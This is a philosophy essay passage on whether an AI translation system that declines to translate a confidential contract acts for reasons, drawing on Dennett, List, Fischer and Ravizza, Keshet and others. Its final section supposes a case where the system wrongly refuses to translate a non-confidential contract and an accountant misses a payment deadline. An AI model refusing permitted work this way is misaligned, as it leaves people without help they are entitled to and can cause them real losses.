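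Where to draw the line between the first two systems depends on how much responsiveness we require. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that weak responsiveness is enough for artificial agents, and that current language models arguably show some already. By that standard, the second system would qualify even if only the prospect of starting a war would make it decline. *Against Coercion* adds that a language model can analyse reasons in depth while remaining passive in execution. It might, for example, write that it ought to withhold the contract and then translate it anyway.

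Anyone who thinks that no machine responds to reasons will object that the first and third systems only appear to do so. The four descriptions show that one pattern of behaviour can occur without the other, but they do not show that the first system has a reason for declining.

### An argument for compatibility

The simplest argument that both ascriptions can be true of the same system relies on the dispositional account of each:

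1. A capability is a disposition to succeed at a task.
2. Reason-responsiveness is a set of dispositions to recognise reasons and to decide differently when they differ.
3. A single thing can have both kinds of disposition at once.
4. Therefore a single system can have a capability and make reason-responsive decisions.

The third premise needs some support, because some dispositions do exclude each other. Nothing is disposed both to sink and to float in the same water. But translating well and declining for reasons concern different stages of what the system does, as a simple formula shows. If the system can produce a correct translation only by attempting one, then

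P(correct) = P(attempt) × P(correct | attempt).

Suppose the system attempts 98% of public contracts and 2% of those that the person asking has no right to see, and that 95% of its attempts at either kind succeed. It will correctly translate about 93% of the public contracts and about 2% of the others. The difference comes entirely from the first factor, which depends on whether there is a reason to decline. The capability is in the second factor, which stays the same. (With so few attempts at forbidden contracts, the evaluator would have to estimate their success rate by having an authorised person ask for the same translations.)

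The formula does not show that the system declines *because* there is a reason to decline, since a filter that looks for one German word could produce the same percentages.

### An argument for conflict

Defenders of two-way powers can reject the second premise. A set of dispositions, they may say, is the wrong kind of thing to constitute a response to reasons:

1. To decide for a reason is to exercise a rational power, and anyone who exercises such a power could have decided otherwise in exactly the same conditions.
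2. Given its weights, its input and the seed for its random numbers, the system could only have declined.
3. Therefore the system did not decide for a reason, and its refusal was a triggered response, like the breaking of a glass.

On this view, saying that the system can translate is harmless. The conflict arises when someone explains its decisions in the same way as its translations, by describing what it would do under each set of conditions. If that description is complete, it leaves nothing for the system to settle.

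This argument would apply to people too if determinism is true, and many of its defenders would accept that. Some theorists go further and hold that people have abilities they do not exercise only if the world is indeterministic in some specific way, as Clarke notes in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*. If the same held for the firm's system, and its world were deterministic, the system would be able to translate only the contracts it does translate. That is hard to believe of a general ability. The firm bought the system because it could translate contracts that nobody had yet written, and the firm could know this without a theory of physics. The argument for conflict is more plausible if its defenders apply it only to decisions.

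Compatibilists should reject the first premise, though they disagree about what should replace it. List reports that almost 60% of professional philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists. The word "triggered" also covers two importantly different cases. A glass breaks when something hits it hard enough, whatever the purpose of the blow. The first system's refusal depends on what a clause means, who is asking and whether anyone has given permission. These facts ought to determine the outcome, even if they leave only one possible.

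Fischer and Ravizza give compatibilists a way to do without the first premise. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza’s View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* presents their theory as a rejection of the traditional idea that control is the ability to do otherwise. In their theory, guidance control depends on what the same kind of process would do if the reasons were different, not on what else it could do in exactly the same conditions. A dispositional account also explains capabilities by what a process would do under different conditions.

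The distinction between control and the ability to do otherwise also matters in practice. Suppose the firm has installed an output filter that would block any English version of the contract, but the model declines on its own and the filter has nothing to block. The product could not have given the accountant a translation, whatever the model decided, just as Jones could not have avoided killing Smith while Black stood ready to interfere. But the filter played no part in the refusal, so it would be odd to say that the model declined for a reason before the filter was installed and for no reason afterwards. An engineer who proves that a refusal was inevitable has therefore not proved that it was unresponsive to reasons.

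Those who see a conflict can give up the claim about determinism and still object. Keshet, for example, thinks that language models fail even compatibilist tests of free will. He also rejects the functionalist reply that a state counts as a belief if it plays the right causal role. He argues that even if a model's internal organisation resembled a person's, its states might not mean anything to the model.

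This objection is better than the one from determinism because it concerns what the system lacks, not whether something fixed its decision. A dispositionalist can answer that recognising confidentiality as a reason consists of having further dispositions, such as applying the idea correctly in unfamiliar cases and dropping the objection once the contract is public. But if Keshet is right that meaning requires something more, a system could have all these dispositions and still not recognise anything as a reason. It is hard to think of an experiment on translation systems that would settle this disagreement. Experiments can show whether a particular system has the dispositions, though, and many systems may not have them.

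### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett would avoid the conflict by asking which description of the system predicts it well. Taking the intentional stance towards something means assuming that it is rational, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The accountant could suppose that the system believes the clause forbids disclosure and wants the firm to keep its promises. She could then predict, without knowing anything about its weights, that it will also refuse to summarise the contract or translate it into French, and that it may suggest asking the legal department.

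In a passage that List quotes, Dennett says that whatever is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system by definition. A physical description of the same system can also be true. Dennett points out that people consist only of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If that does not prevent people from having reasons, being a calculation that runs on chips does not by itself prevent a model from having them.

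This may make reasons too easy to ascribe, since we can say that even a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dung uses Dennett's approach for a minimal kind of goal, but counts a thing as having goals only if saying so helps us predict, understand or control what it does. He thinks that a pocket calculator fails this test because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state, but that a chess program sometimes passes. Even a system that passes may not act for reasons in Dung's more demanding sense.

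Dung also distinguishes two ways in which a system with goals can choose. Under habitual control, it has learned which actions tend to work in which situations. Under goal-directed control, it represents the possible outcomes and their value, and picks an action on that basis. If training had given the firm's system a habit of declining whenever it found a confidentiality clause, it would probably keep declining even after the parties had published the contract. A system that represented the consequences of disclosure could work out that there was nothing left to protect. Until the contract is published, the accountant's simple story about beliefs and wants predicts both systems equally well. A few easy successes with the intentional stance are therefore not enough reason to assume that it will keep working.

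### List's account of choice

List uses Dennett's intentional stance to identify agents but does not define agency by it. He thinks that the stance's usefulness in explaining a system is evidence that the system is an agent, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Physicists similarly infer that gravity is real from how much it explains. On this view, a system could be an agent without anyone having recognised it as one, and people could be wrong to treat a system as an agent.

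Unlike Fischer and Ravizza, List holds that free will requires alternative possibilities. He argues that explaining behaviour by an agent's goals already assumes that the agent had alternatives. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them based on her preferences and picked one. To explain the refusal in the same way, we have to assume that translating and declining were both options for the system.

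List responds to determinism by arguing that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose we describe the firm's system as an agent that is unsure whether the accountant may see the contract and wants both to help her and to keep confidences. Many exact physical states fit that description, and a deterministic rule takes each to a single outcome. An outcome is possible relative to the description if at least one state that fits it leads to that outcome. If some of these states lead to a refusal and others to a translation, both are possible for the agent, although only one is possible given its exact physical state. List therefore places the choice at the level of the agent and denies that the computer running it has free will as a physical device.

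This shows that an algorithm can be deterministic while the agent-level description is not, but it does not by itself show that the agent chooses. A die does not choose, yet all six numbers are possible relative to the description "someone has rolled the die", even though the mechanics may allow only one. List can accept this, because he also requires goals and causal control, which dice lack.

A system that respects confidentiality perfectly is a more awkward case. Suppose it declines to disclose whenever it is certain that disclosure would be wrong and cares about nothing else as much. Every physical state that fits this description then leads to a refusal, so the argument from levels no longer shows that the system has an alternative. List thinks that predictable agents can still choose. He gives the example that he always orders a non-alcoholic drink, and his friends can predict this,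 but he still has a choice each time. That is plausible, but it seems to assume that an option is something the agent could select if it preferred to. This brings us close to the old conditional analysis, or at least means we need a further account of what makes an option available.

Steward could also object that List's alternatives are too weak. She asks whether the agent could act otherwise if *everything* beforehand were the same, whereas List's argument depends on letting the physical details vary. His argument explains how we can reasonably speak of AI systems as choosing, but it does not show that they have the kind of power she thinks agents have. Fischer and Ravizza's account requires neither kind of alternative.

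List recommends attributing choice to a system only when doing so is clearly superior as an explanation, so he does not attribute free will to every program that picks the best option. A chess computer compares moves, but we can explain it just as well as a device that turns each position into the next. The firm's system might likewise be explained as a filter that reacts to the German word for "confidential". Such a filter would block a contract that says it is *no longer* confidential, while an agent that understood the restriction would translate it. If the system behaves like the filter in such cases, we don't need to mention choice to explain it.

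List also considers the objection that AI systems act only when someone prompts them, which resembles Vetter and Jaster's point that an agent must be able to initiate an action. He replies that a system may exercise agency only in phases, like a hibernating animal whose agency is dormant for months. This reply is fair for a system that pursues a task for hours after one instruction. It is less helpful for one that answers a single question and stops, though a person too can decide for a reason when someone else has raised the question.

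### What follows from treating a system as responsive

People can treat a system as having reasons without any evidence that it does. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* notes that it feels natural to talk to a language model as if it were a person, and asks whether this is justified. Ease of conversation is a poor reason to think so, and it is better evidence if the description has held up in tests where a simpler explanation would have failed. For Dennett, a system that passes enough of these tests *is* responsive to reasons in the only sense that matters. List would take the results as evidence of a further fact, while Keshet would say that we learn from them only how to predict the system.

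When the aim is prediction, ascribing reasons to a system is justified if it successfully predicts the system's behavior. If the firm wants to know whether the system will reveal contracts, the further claim that the system really has reasons adds nothing. But it is useful to know how the system works, because a filter and an agent that behave alike today may behave differently when a contract uses an unusual phrase.

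Criticism can mean several things. The firm can call a refusal mistaken by comparing it with the right decision, and Keshet accepts that we can judge a model's outputs in this way. A lawyer might also tell the system that the clause expired last year, which makes sense if the system tends to change its decision when such a point is correct and keep it when the point is wrong. Here too, it is enough to treat the system as responsive, as long as there is evidence for doing so. But if the lawyer adds that the system ought to be ashamed, she assumes much more than that it will revise its answer.

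Blame requires the most. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Free Will* explains that the philosophical debate centres on "basic desert", in which a responsible person deserves praise or blame regardless of the consequences. Showing that it is useful to treat a system as an agent cannot show that it deserves either, because usefulness is a matter of consequences. List thinks that even a system that really has free will might not be responsible, since responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking. He believes great apes probably have free will but largely lack that capacity. Blame that aims only to improve future behaviour requires less, and Kasirzadeh and McGeer's basic sense of responsibility, in which an agent regulates its own performance, may be enough for it.

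List compares AI systems with companies, which people already describe as having goals and making choices. He cites Kendy Hess, who argues that companies act from their own reason-responsive processes and are morally responsible for what they do. The comparison makes it easier to accept that something without a brain could decide for reasons. It helps less with blame, because a company has money to compensate people and managers who can change its policies, and the firm's translation system has neither.

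Now suppose the contract was not confidential, but the accountant believed the system's reply and missed a payment deadline. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma about such statements: either chatbots do not really speak, or we need to broaden our notion of responsibility. The firm should compensate the supplier it paid late whether or not this dilemma is resolved. It chose the system, decided which contracts to give it and could have told staff to check its refusals. If the firm did not have them checked, the system's excellent German and plausible reason for declining do not excuse it from responsibility.
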